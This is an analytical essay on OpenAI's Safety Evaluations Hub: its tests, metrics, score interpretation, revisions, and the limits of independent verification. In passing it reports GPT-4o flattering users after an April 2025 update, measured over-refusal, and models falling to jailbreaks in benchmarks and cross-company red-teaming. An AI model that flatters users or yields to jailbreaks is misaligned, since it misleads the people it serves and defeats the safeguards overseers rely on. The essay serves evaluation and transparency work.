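# Outside assessments of the OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub as a transparency measure

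## What the hub publishes and how it was received

On 14 May 2025, OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a public web page that shows how its AI models score on a selection of its own safety tests. These tests check whether a model follows its developer's safety rules. Testers give the model a set of prompts, grade the answers and report the share that pass. Before then, OpenAI had published such scores mainly in system cards, the reports it issues when it releases a model. The hub shows the scores of many models side by side, and OpenAI promised to keep updating it.

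OpenAI presents the page as a step towards transparency. How much it improves transparency depends on whether OpenAI keeps it current, who picks the tests, whether outsiders can check the scores, and which risks the page leaves out. Judging this requires some understanding of what the scores measure, and they are easy to misread.

### Four groups of tests

When it opened, OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) covered text conversations only, in four groups of tests: disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and instruction hierarchy.

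The tests for disallowed content give a model requests it should refuse under OpenAI's policies, such as requests for hateful material or illicit advice. They use a standard set of prompts and a harder "challenge" set. An automatic scoring tool, called an autograder, computes two metrics. The first, not_unsafe, is the share of answers that do not break OpenAI's policy or its Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. A model could score perfectly on this metric by refusing everything, so the second, not_overrefuse, is the share of harmless requests with which the model complied. The system card for OpenAI's o1 model (OpenAI, 2024) gives translating the sentence "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish as an example of a harmless request.

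The hub reports results on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It uses jailbreaks that human testers devised and StrongReject, an academic benchmark. Souly, Lu and colleagues introduced StrongReject in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) because they found that existing methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Jailbreaks that defeat a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so an attack can appear to succeed and still yield little of use. OpenAI's metric for StrongReject, goodness@0.1, scores how safe the model's answers are against the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best for each forbidden request, so the result is much closer to a worst case than to an average.

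OpenAI uses two sets of questions to test for hallucinations, which are factual errors that a model presents as true. The first is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built at OpenAI and describe in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The second, PersonQA, asks for publicly available facts about people. 이 (2025) noted in *Safety evaluations hub*, slides for a laboratory seminar at Seoul National University, that OpenAI has not released PersonQA. For both sets, the hub reports accuracy (how often the model was right) and hallucination rate (how often it made something up). The models answer without web browsing, and OpenAI expects that browsing would improve some results.

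The last group tests which instructions a model follows when they conflict. OpenAI ranks system messages highest, then developer messages, then user messages. Developer messages are those that the maker of an application attaches to every prompt. The score is the share of conflicts in which the model obeyed the higher-ranking message. In one test in the o1 system card, the model is told to act as a maths tutor and not reveal the answer, while the user tries to trick it into doing so.

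### Reading the launch scores

Five days after the launch, eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is 'Making AI Models More Secure'* (2025) reported how OpenAI's models scored in each group. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better for all but the hallucination rate.

| Test | Metric | Scores across models at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | not_unsafe | 0.99 for most models, slightly lower for three |
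| Disallowed content | not_overrefuse | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| StrongReject | goodness@0.1 | 0.23 to 0.85 |
| Human-sourced jailbreaks | safe answers | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| SimpleQA | accuracy | 0.09 to 0.59 |
| SimpleQA | hallucination rate | 0.41 to 0.86 |
| PersonQA | accuracy | 0.17 to 0.70 |
| PersonQA | hallucination rate | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| System against user message | conflicts passed | 0.50 to 0.85 |
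| Developer against user message | conflicts passed | 0.15 to 0.77 |
| System against developer message | conflicts passed | 0.55 to 0.93 |

The near-perfect scores on disallowed content carry little information. In the o1 system card, GPT-4o scored 0.99 and o1 scored 1.00 on the standard prompts, but they scored 0.713 and 0.92 on the harder ones. By August 2025, OpenAI itself described the standard set as "relatively saturated" in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and planned to drop it. The hub also breaks results down by type of content, where small samples can mislead. In OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), o4-mini scored 0.93 for extremist propaganda and o3 scored 1, but the category held only 30 prompts, of which o4-mini refused 28.

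The hub's two jailbreak tests use different metrics, which makes their scores hard to compare. eWEEK concluded from the ranges in the table that the models were robust against manual attacks but still susceptible to automated ones. But the automated test uses goodness@0.1, which counts only the most effective tenth of the techniques, so its score would be lower than a plain average even if both kinds of attack were equally dangerous. The o3 and o4-mini card scores both tests by not_unsafe, and the gap nearly disappears: o1 scores 0.97 on each, o3 scores 1 and 0.97, and o4-mini scores 0.99 and 0.96. The hub's ranges include older models that the card does not cover, so some real difference may remain, but much of the contrast that eWEEK reported probably comes from the metric.

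The hallucination figures raise a more basic problem, which is what each rate is a share of. The hub describes SimpleQA as measuring "model accuracy for attempted answers". Taken literally, this would mean leaving out the questions that a model declined to answer:

accuracy on attempted answers = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

Accuracy and hallucination rate on SimpleQA are both shares of all questions, although the hub's description suggests otherwise. If both were shares of attempted questions, they would always add up to 1, and in OpenAI's system cards they often do not. The o1 card gives o1 an accuracy of 0.47 and a hallucination rate of 0.44, and gives o1-mini 0.07 and 0.60. The remainder is the share of questions that the model did not attempt, about a third in o1-mini's case. Wei and colleagues found that o1-preview answered 42.7% of all questions correctly and 47.0% of those it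 attempted. The o1 card puts its accuracy at 0.42, close to the first figure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% of questions right and 26% wrong and did not answer the other 52%. The GPT-5 card lists the first two numbers as that model's accuracy and hallucination rate. PersonQA seems to work the same way, since its rates in the cards also add up to less than 1.

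Accuracy alone is a poor guide to reliability because the denominator includes questions the model declined to answer. On the same test, OpenAI's older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly, slightly more than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it got 75% wrong because it almost never declined to answer. Readers of the hub therefore need both the accuracy and the error rate for the same model. eWEEK's ranges do not identify the models at either end, so they cannot be used to calculate how often any model declined to answer.

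The hallucination rates of 0.41 to 0.86 come from SimpleQA, whose questions are short but not easy. Question writers had to check each one against four answers from OpenAI's own models and could keep it only if at least one answer was wrong. The rates are useful for comparing models, but they do not show how often ChatGPT gets everyday questions wrong or misleads its users, especially when it can search the web. eWEEK nonetheless read them as a sign of trouble with "straightforward queries".

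### How the hub differs from a system card

OpenAI took the hub's tests from its system cards, so the hub offered no new kinds of evidence at launch. It added comparisons across models, and OpenAI promised to publish later figures. A system card describes a model at its launch, while the hub, in OpenAI's words, "allows us to share metrics on an ongoing basis".

This is needed because models change after release. The o1 card of December 2024 reported an accuracy of 0.55 and a hallucination rate of 0.20 for o1 on PersonQA. Four months later, the o3 and o4-mini card, which compares new models with the latest versions of the old ones, reported 0.47 and 0.16 for o1, so the launch figures were out of date.

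The hub's figures do not always match those in the system cards, however. The o1 card gives GPT-4o a not_overrefuse score of 0.91 on the standard prompts. The hub included versions of GPT-4o in May 2025, but according to eWEEK no model there scored above 0.80. A new version of the model, different prompts or a stricter autograder could each explain the drop, and outsiders cannot tell which did.

System cards also cover far more than the hub. The one for o3 and o4-mini reports on image inputs, identifying people in photographs, bias and image generation. It summarises assessments by three outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and gives test results under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. The hub had none of this at launch. OpenAI said on the hub that it was incomplete, so a critic who objects only to that is repeating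 the company's own point. OpenAI called the contents a "subset" of its safety evaluations, "only intended to provide a snapshot", and told readers to consult the system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments as well.

The roles of the hub and the system cards have since become less distinct. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site, where the company now collects its system cards, lists addenda and updates to the cards for its GPT-6 models from October 2026, so a card can now be updated after release.

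### The launch and its coverage

OpenAI launched the hub amid criticism of its safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times had reported that the company was giving safety testers only days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* took its headline from a current tester whom the newspaper had quoted. The Korean business daily Maeil connected the hub with such criticism the day after the launch. According to 이, who drew on the article, OpenAI was accused of rushing the tests on some leading models and publishing no technical report for others, and users were complaining that an update had made GPT-4o flatter them. According to the slides, the hub's ostensible purpose was transparency, but its actual purpose was damage control.

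CNBC put the hub in a similar context. In its launch story, which NBC Miami republished as *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'*, CNBC noted that the announcement came hours after it had reported that leading AI companies were putting products ahead of research, which alarmed industry experts. CNBC had contacted OpenAI well before publishing that report, so OpenAI knew unfavourable coverage was coming. This makes a connection plausible, but CNBC did not claim one and nobody has produced evidence of OpenAI's motives.

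The same story revisited a dispute over o1. Critics had found that OpenAI did not run some of its tests on the released version of the model. Zvi Mowshowitz called this unacceptable in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a December 2024 newsletter post. Mowshowitz argued that such tests are meant to establish that a model is not dangerous, and that results from a weaker version can only show the minimum the released one can do. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CNBC that the Preparedness Framework tests had used near-final versions, and that the small changes made afterwards could not have produced a significant jump in intelligence or reasoning. Heidecke conceded that OpenAI had missed a chance to explain the difference more clearly.

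In the o1 card, OpenAI describes the late changes as better handling of formats and instructions. These sound minor, but a model that follows instructions poorly may fail tests for reasons that have little to do with its abilities. Mowshowitz went too far, however, in assuming that the ordinary safety evaluations had not been run on the released model either. According to OpenAI's card, they were run on the release version, and only the preparedness tests and the external red teaming (attempts by outsiders to provoke unsafe behaviour) used the earlier one. The hub's scores for disallowed content, jailbreaks and hallucinations belong to the undisputed part of the testing, so the page would not have helped to settle the argument over o1.

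Most other reports were short and stayed close to OpenAI's text. Investing.com's AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025), did not evaluate the hub. eWEEK called the hub an "unprecedented opportunity" for users to understand the safety protocols behind the technology. dig.watch's *OpenAI launches AI safety hub* presented it as a departure from the secrecy of 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 over fears of misuse. In July, Vargas (2025), an authority on project management, recommended the hub on Instagram as "a meaningful move toward transparency and trust".

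Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* was the sceptical one among the English-language reports. It mentioned the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI and objected that the company both runs the tests and decides which results to share.

The record of outside responses to the hub is thin for a page that a leading AI company offered as a contribution to transparency across its field. It consists of a few news items, most of them from the first week, a set of seminar slides and a social media post. None quotes an AI safety researcher or a watchdog group on the hub, and no such researcher or group appears to have published an assessment of it. Researchers and watchdog groups have written a good deal about how AI companies report on their own safety, and much of it applies to the hub, but they were writing about other documents.

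## Whether the hub provides continuing public reporting

OpenAI's main argument for the hub is that system cards record a model's scores at launch, while a single page showing successive models' results on the same tests lets outsiders follow later changes.

The premise about system cards was mostly true in May 2025. OpenAI did retest older models, such as o1, for comparison with new ones, but it published those results only when it released a new model, and only for the models it chose to compare.

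After GPT-4o's release, users complained about its flattery. According to the slides by 이, OpenAI admitted on X on 28 April 2025, and on its blog on 2 May, that an update of 25 April had made the flattery worse. The hub opened less than two weeks after the blog post. Even regular updates to the hub would not have revealed this change, because none of its four groups of tests measured flattery.

The last part of the argument, about comparing models on the same tests, is the most demanding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so its scores are generally not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. This strengthens the case for something like the hub, because outsiders cannot build a reliable long-run comparison by copying numbers from old cards, while OpenAI can build one by rerunning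 its older models whenever it changes a test. The hub would have the same problem as the system cards if it only put new scores next to old ones from a different version of the test.

OpenAI says on the hub that it will update the page "periodically". Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*, a TechCrunch report from launch day, quotes the company as intending to update the hub with "major model updates". Neither phrase sets an interval, and OpenAI did not define "major".

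### What one update changed

An update to GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, shows what is at stake. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the version of 15 August with one meant to recognise and support people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the two versions:

| Test | Metric | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | not_unsafe | 0.273 | 0.926 |
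| Emotional reliance | not_unsafe | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, intent | not_unsafe | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Extremism | not_unsafe | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| StrongReject, non-violent crime | not_unsafe | 0.926 | 0.957 |
| SimpleQA | accuracy | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| SimpleQA | hallucination rate | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Most of the safety scores rose, some steeply, but the model became slightly less reliable on facts. The two SimpleQA rates add up to 0.95 for the August version and 0.96 for the October version, so the newer version also declined to answer slightly less often.

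The SimpleQA differences most likely reflect a slight decline, though they are small enough that chance could explain part of them. With about 4,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between two such rates is roughly 0.011, treating the two runs as independent. The fall in accuracy is then a little under two standard errors, and the rise in hallucinations is a little under three. The uncertainty is probably smaller than this because both versions answered the same questions, but rounding the published figures to two decimals adds some uncertainty.

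Someone relying on the August figures would have missed both the large improvement and the small decline. The decline is arguably the better argument for continuing disclosure, because it happened outside the area OpenAI was trying to improve. A company announcing an update has every reason to report the scores it set out to raise, but running the same wider set of tests each time also reveals side effects.

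OpenAI published the comparison on 27 October in an addendum to a system card, 24 days after deploying the new version. It is unclear whether the hub also showed the comparison. The addendum does not mention the hub, and the later descriptions of the page list its tests without giving scores for either version. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have counted the new version as a "major" update, since it had a large effect on how ChatGPT dealt with vulnerable users but did not come with a new model name.

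### The hub in the AI Safety Index

The most prominent outside record of the hub is in the Summer 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, which grades leading AI companies on their safety practices. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It lists the hub as "an ongoing overview of safety test results" with updated results for nine models.

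The institute used "ongoing", which was OpenAI's own word for the hub, as a description rather than a verdict. It stopped collecting evidence on 24 June 2025, less than six weeks after the hub opened, which was too early to tell whether OpenAI would maintain it. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

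The index's grades are even less informative about the hub. For the Summer 2025 edition, the institute gathered public documents and survey answers on seven companies and sorted them under 33 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Six outside experts then read the evidence and gave the companies letter grades in the domains they covered, which was not always all six. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

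OpenAI received a B for information sharing in both 2025 editions and a B- in Summer 2026, but that domain has no indicator for publishing test results. In Summer 2025 its six indicators covered disclosing system prompts, disclosing intended model behaviour, reporting to a G7 process, answering the institute's survey, reporting serious incidents, and openness about extreme risks. The institute put the hub under risk assessment, where OpenAI got a C. The hub appeared there as an extra item in a row on transparency, below a count of the pages in the o3 and o4-mini system card. The experts may have taken the hub into account, but the published grades don't show that they did.

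The institute has since published two more editions, the Winter 2025 *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the Summer 2026 *AI Safety Index* (2026). Their tables on dangerous-capability evaluations, where the hub had appeared, no longer mention it. The winter edition dropped the whole transparency row for every company, so the omission does not show that the institute thought the hub had lapsed. OpenAI's risk assessment grade rose from C to B in the same edition, so losing the entry evidently did not hurt its grade.

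### Revision without notice

OpenAI can rewrite the hub at any time, which makes it a weaker record than a series of dated documents. No named critic appears to have made this objection, but it follows from how the page works. OpenAI says on the hub that it regularly updates its evaluation methods as older ones stop showing meaningful differences between models. This is sensible testing practice, but it conflicts with the aim of showing performance "over time".

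Suppose OpenAI replaces a test and then adds a new model. The difference between the new model's score and the old model's earlier score has two parts:

change in score = (new model on new test − old model on new test) + (old model on new test − old model on old test)

When a test is replaced, a change in scores can reflect a difference between the models, a difference between the tests, or both. For example, if an old model scored 0.45 on the old test and would have scored 0.53 on the replacement, a new model that scores 0.55 on the replacement is better by only 0.02. The other 0.08 of the apparent gain comes from the easier test. Readers need the old model's score on the new test to separate the two effects.

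OpenAI supplied this kind of score in its October 2025 addendum, when it retrospectively ran the August version on new tests for mental health and emotional reliance. Without the August results, the October scores of 0.926 and 0.976 would have had no baseline, and people outside the company could not have known how poorly the August version had scored.

When OpenAI removes a model from the page, the remaining scores stay comparable with one another, but readers lose a point from which to measure progress. If the removed model scored poorly, the range of scores on the page also improves even though no model has become safer. Once OpenAI has withdrawn a model from its products, outsiders cannot rerun the tests on it, even when the questions are public.

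Dated versions and a change log would solve most of this with little extra work. OpenAI would list each score with the exact model version, the test and grader versions, and the date of the run. The log would record each addition, replacement and removal, and the old figures would stay available. OpenAI already does some of this. eWEEK's account of the launch scores includes a model identified by date, GPT-4o-2024-05-13, and OpenAI distinguishes two versions of GPT-5.6 by month of release in its August 2026 card. A change log could also have explained the gap between GPT-4o's overrefusal scores on the hub and in the o1 card.

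Outsiders can keep their own log of changes, within limits. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, stored OpenAI's general safety page on 19 August and 5 September 2026 and published the differences. Several links to older system cards had disappeared from the list, and a "Load more" button had appeared. ConductAtlas rated the change low in severity. Such tracking shows that a page has changed but not why, and it works less well for scores that appear only when a reader selects them. An unofficial copy of the hub stored in February 2026 has the explanatory text but no scores.

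### Signs that OpenAI revised the page

Comparing the surviving descriptions of the hub suggests that OpenAI has revised it at least once, and probably twice. The clearest evidence is *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, a tutorial on a personal website, in a copy stored on 10 February 2026. Several of the details in it are missing from the text dated 14 May 2025:

| | Text dated 14 May 2025 | Tutorial stored in February 2026 |
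|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | standard and challenge sets | the same two, plus Production Benchmarks |
| Standard set | no comment on its difficulty | "largely saturated" |
| Factual questions | SimpleQA | SimpleQA, in a variant called "simpleqa-verified" |

The Production Benchmarks are a harder set of tests, with many multi-turn conversations, that OpenAI was already using in system cards by October 2025. Their presence on the hub is good evidence that OpenAI updated the page after its launch, as it had promised. The tutorial could include details from system cards, but it gives the hub as its only source, and the label "simpleqa-verified" is too specific to be a loose paraphrase.

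A log should include an explanation of changes like the one to SimpleQA. The new variant's name suggests that someone has checked or corrected the questions, but the tutorial still lists 4,000 of them. It has no information on how the variant differs from the original or whether OpenAI ran its older models on it. Until these details are known, readers cannot safely compare a SimpleQA score from the hub in 2026 with one from May 2025.

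OpenAI may also have made a smaller revision before this one. On launch day Investing.com called the first group of tests "harmful content", as did 이's slides six days later and the Future of Life Institute that summer. The unofficial copy calls the same group "disallowed content" but still carries the line "Last updated: May 14, 2025". The simplest explanation is that OpenAI renamed the group without changing the date. If so, the date at the top of the page does not reliably show when OpenAI last edited it. This evidence is weaker than the tutorial's because the copy is unofficial.

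### The Deployment Safety site

The date of OpenAI's last update to the hub cannot be established. OpenAI still listed the hub among its safety work in an October 2025 document on keeping users safe (OpenAI, 2025). The February 2026 tutorial is the latest dated description of the hub's contents. By August 2026, OpenAI's general safety page directed readers who wanted more detail to "the deployment safety hub", the company's separate site for system cards.

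OpenAI says its Deployment Safety site covers "how deployed models perform in evaluations" and the steps the company takes to improve over time, which is close to the hub's original purpose. The site's front page, as stored on 24 November 2026, does not mention the Safety Evaluations Hub. OpenAI may have replaced the hub with the new site or may be maintaining both, and it does not explain on either site how the two are related.

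Much of the hub's reporting now appears in the system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) lists four successive Instant models' scores on the same tests in one table. The August card covers an update to ChatGPT and includes unfavourable results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced, although OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its experiments with live use. The cards are dated, so a reader can cite a score and know which release it belongs to.

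System cards are less good at showing long trends. In the August card, OpenAI compares the new models with only one predecessor on disallowed content, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. It now measures hallucinations on difficult prompts drawn partly from real ChatGPT conversations instead of on SimpleQA, so the results cannot extend the comparison it published for GPT-5 Instant in 2025. To know whether ChatGPT's default model has become more truthful since then, readers would need results for old and new models on the same test, which OpenAI set up the hub to provide.

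## Who chooses the tests and who checks the results

When the hub opened, Engadget objected that OpenAI is both "doing these tests and choosing what information to share publicly", so nothing guarantees that the company will disclose all its concerns. This combines two objections, that OpenAI decides which tests appear on the hub and that nobody outside the company confirms the scores. The first is enough to support Engadget's conclusion, because a company can report every score accurately and still leave out a test whose results would have worried people.

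Choosing the tests and checking the results are two problems that need different remedies. An auditor who checked every number on the hub could still miss a test that OpenAI never put there. If outsiders chose the tests but OpenAI ran and graded them, readers would still have to trust OpenAI's scores.

### How accurate scores can mislead

On a saturated test almost every model passes, so even a large change in safety barely affects the score. Suppose an update halves a model's rate of unsafe answers. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 120 prompts per version if the old version failed 30% of them, and about 4,700 if it failed 1%.

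The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 shows that a saturated test can hide declines in safety. OpenAI conceded that its standard set for disallowed content "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes", so it also ran the harder Production Benchmarks. There, gpt-5-main, the successor to GPT-4o, did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for illicit help, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the sexual exploitation failures by hand and judged them to be of low severity. For threatening hate speech, OpenAI pointed out that o4-mini did about as badly, with a score of 0.724. Readers would have seen little sign of either decline in the near-perfect scores on the standard set.

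OpenAI published these results itself, and the hub included a harder "challenge" set from the start, so the company was not using the easier standard set to hide weaker results. But it was slow to retire the standard set. A copy of the tutorial saved in February 2026 still lists it, six months after OpenAI announced plans to drop it.

The method of attack affects a model's safety score as much as the difficulty of the questions does. The Future of Life Institute collected results from two outside teams that tested DeepSeek's R1 model with requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. In Stanford University's test, R1 scored 0.47 out of 1. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used automated jailbreaks on 50 of the prompts and succeeded with every one. Both results can be accurate, but a company that published only the first would make its model look much safer.

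OpenAI had a similar choice with StrongReject, and on the hub it chose the stricter metric, which counts only the most effective jailbreaks. That choice and the high hallucination rates OpenAI published on the hub are evidence against the suspicion that it picked the hub's contents to flatter its models.

Researchers were criticising AI companies' choice of tests before the hub existed. *HELM Safety* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, described the safety benchmarks that developers report as "relatively narrow and idiosyncratic". It cited a count by Röttger and colleagues, who found that only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. The hub fits this description fairly well, since StrongReject appears to be its only test designed outside OpenAI.

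### The missing test for sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is the clearest example of a risk the hub left out. According to 이, many users reported after the April 2025 update to GPT-4o that the model praised them even when they described doing something wrong, such as killing animals. OpenAI withdrew the update weeks before the hub launched and changed the standing instructions of the version that stayed in use. A model as sycophantic as the withdrawn version could still have scored perfectly on all four of the hub's groups of tests.

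No named critic appears to have raised the hub's lack of a sycophancy test, and OpenAI may simply not have had one ready to publish. By August it had one, and the GPT-5 card lists sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for gpt-5-main and 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The GPT-4o score is for the most recent version at the time, so it does not show how sycophantic the withdrawn version was.

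OpenAI responds to complaints about outdated tests by replacing the tests. It says on the hub that it regularly updates its methods "to account for new modalities and emerging risks", and it later added the Production Benchmarks. This works well for saturation but less well for selection, because OpenAI still decides when a test is out of date and which new risks to test for. With GPT-4o, users were complaining publicly about sycophancy months before OpenAI published these scores. If OpenAI listed all the safety tests it runs, including those whose scores it withholds, readers could at least see what is missing.

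### Whether anyone has confirmed the scores

To verify a score, someone would have to confirm that OpenAI copied it correctly, that OpenAI tested the model it names, that the grader judged the answers properly, and that the test measures what OpenAI says it does.

The hub's scores for disallowed content come from an automatic grader, which is hard to assess from outside. In a separate test of factual errors, reported in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI asked people to check its automatic grader's judgments, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. That conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI both built the grader and settled the disagreements. An independent check of the hub would therefore have to include a sample of its grader's judgments.

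For its Summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute asked whether companies commission independent experts to verify their internal dangerous-capability evaluations and to judge the quality of the tests and the company's interpretation of the results. These evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm. The institute entered "None" for all seven companies, including OpenAI.

This finding dates from June 2025 and applies only partly to the hub. The hub had no dangerous-capability evaluations, so the institute did not establish whether anyone had reviewed the hub's tests. Still, a company that had not commissioned a review of its most consequential tests is unlikely to have commissioned one of its routine tests, and OpenAI mentions no outside reviewer on the hub. The institute argued that developers have an incentive to choose lenient conditions or underreport alarming results,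 because a bad result can delay a launch. This reasoning also applies to the hub, but less strongly, because a bad score there is more likely to embarrass OpenAI than to delay a launch.

OpenAI lets outsiders run their own tests before a release, and it described the terms in its answers to the institute's survey about o3 and o4-mini. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI publishes mutually agreed excerpts from their reports, but it has the final say over what goes into the system card. It paid some testers and said that payment did not depend on their findings. The longest access any tester had was two to three weeks.

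OpenAI produces the hub's scores itself, so these terms do not affect them. The terms matter to the hub's readers because OpenAI refers them to the system cards for a fuller picture, and the outside findings in those cards have gone through OpenAI first. Even with the need for approval, some findings are available outside the cards, as METR, one of the testers, published its own report on o3 and o4-mini.

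Outsiders can also test OpenAI's models without the company's help. Cisco and its partners ran their automated jailbreaks on two of the models, and the attacks succeeded on 86% of the prompts with GPT-4o and 26% with o1-preview. These results are consistent with OpenAI's finding that o1 handled difficult harmful requests much better than GPT-4o, but they do not confirm any particular number on the hub, because the prompts and attacks were different.

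To confirm a reported score, outsiders would have to repeat the same test on the same version of the model. They can attempt this for SimpleQA and StrongReject, whose questions are public, but not for PersonQA, which OpenAI has not released. But published questions can end up in a model's training data, and a model that has already seen the answers will score better than it should. A developer can measure this overlap and report it, but as of 2025 none of the major companies did so adequately, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

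### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index measures how much AI companies disclose about their main models and how they build and distribute them. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Seven companies, including OpenAI, submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more.

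The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a reversal of earlier progress. The two figures are not directly comparable, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter. The mix of companies also changed, and while every company in the 2024 index had submitted its own report, some in 2025 did not, and they scored considerably lower than those that did. Some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, so part of the decline is real, but the averages do not show how much.

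The findings on evaluations are more useful for judging the hub. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts others would need to repeat them. Four companies, including OpenAI, tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only IBM made its risk evaluations reproducible. Five companies, including OpenAI, named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. OpenAI was thus ahead of most of the field in publishing safety scores at all, but outsiders could do little to check them.

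Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the company's answers and its score on each indicator. OpenAI earned 35 points, 14 fewer than the year before. It received a point for publishing risk evaluations but none for making them reproducible. OpenAI had cited its public testing code, but the researchers replied that the code did not seem to cover some of the risk tests, such as those on cyberattacks. OpenAI also missed the point for outside testing before release because it had named the testers without disclosing the terms of their work or any payments. It had given the Future of Life Institute much of that information in its survey answers.

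The report never cites the hub. OpenAI prepared its answers in May and June 2025, just after opening the page, and cited the o3 system card as evidence of its risk evaluations. That was reasonable, since the indicator requires results published at a model's release. But for the indicator on change logs, OpenAI cited its release notes rather than the hub. The index therefore does not assess the hub. The hub would probably fail the index's reproducibility standard, which requires open code and prompts for every risk evaluation, if only because PersonQA is private.

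### Checks by a rival and by embedded assessors

In 2025, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, the outside check that came closest to the hub's subject matter. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards for the tests, which covered jailbreaks, hallucinations, instruction hierarchy and deceptive behaviour.

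The hub also covers all but the last of these subjects, and some of the tests look the same. Chronist's *Key Findings from Anthropic × OpenAI Joint Safety Evaluation* lists a version of StrongReject, SimpleQA without web browsing, and conflicts between system and user messages. But Chronist was summarising OpenAI's account of the exchange, so OpenAI apparently ran these tests. OpenAI's SimpleQA scores for Claude do not verify its scores for GPT-4o, and any results it gave for its own models were still self-reported. No figure on the hub appears to have been checked in the exchange.

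The cross-testing exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic provided some independent evidence about OpenAI's models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models such as o3 resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were open to misuse. A rival has little reason to overlook such weaknesses. But readers cannot count on the exercise being repeated regularly. In eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, Anthropic says it expects closely coordinated exercises like this to be "a small part" of its safety evaluation.

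OpenAI's later plans for outside testing focused on more serious risks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) described third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gave them much the same purpose. Routine scores for hallucinations or overrefusal do not obviously belong in that category.

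In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four safety and research organisations would work as "embedded assessors" with access to some of its internal models and training processes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought this fell well short of the "employee-like access" chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was narrow, that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, said its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

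OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

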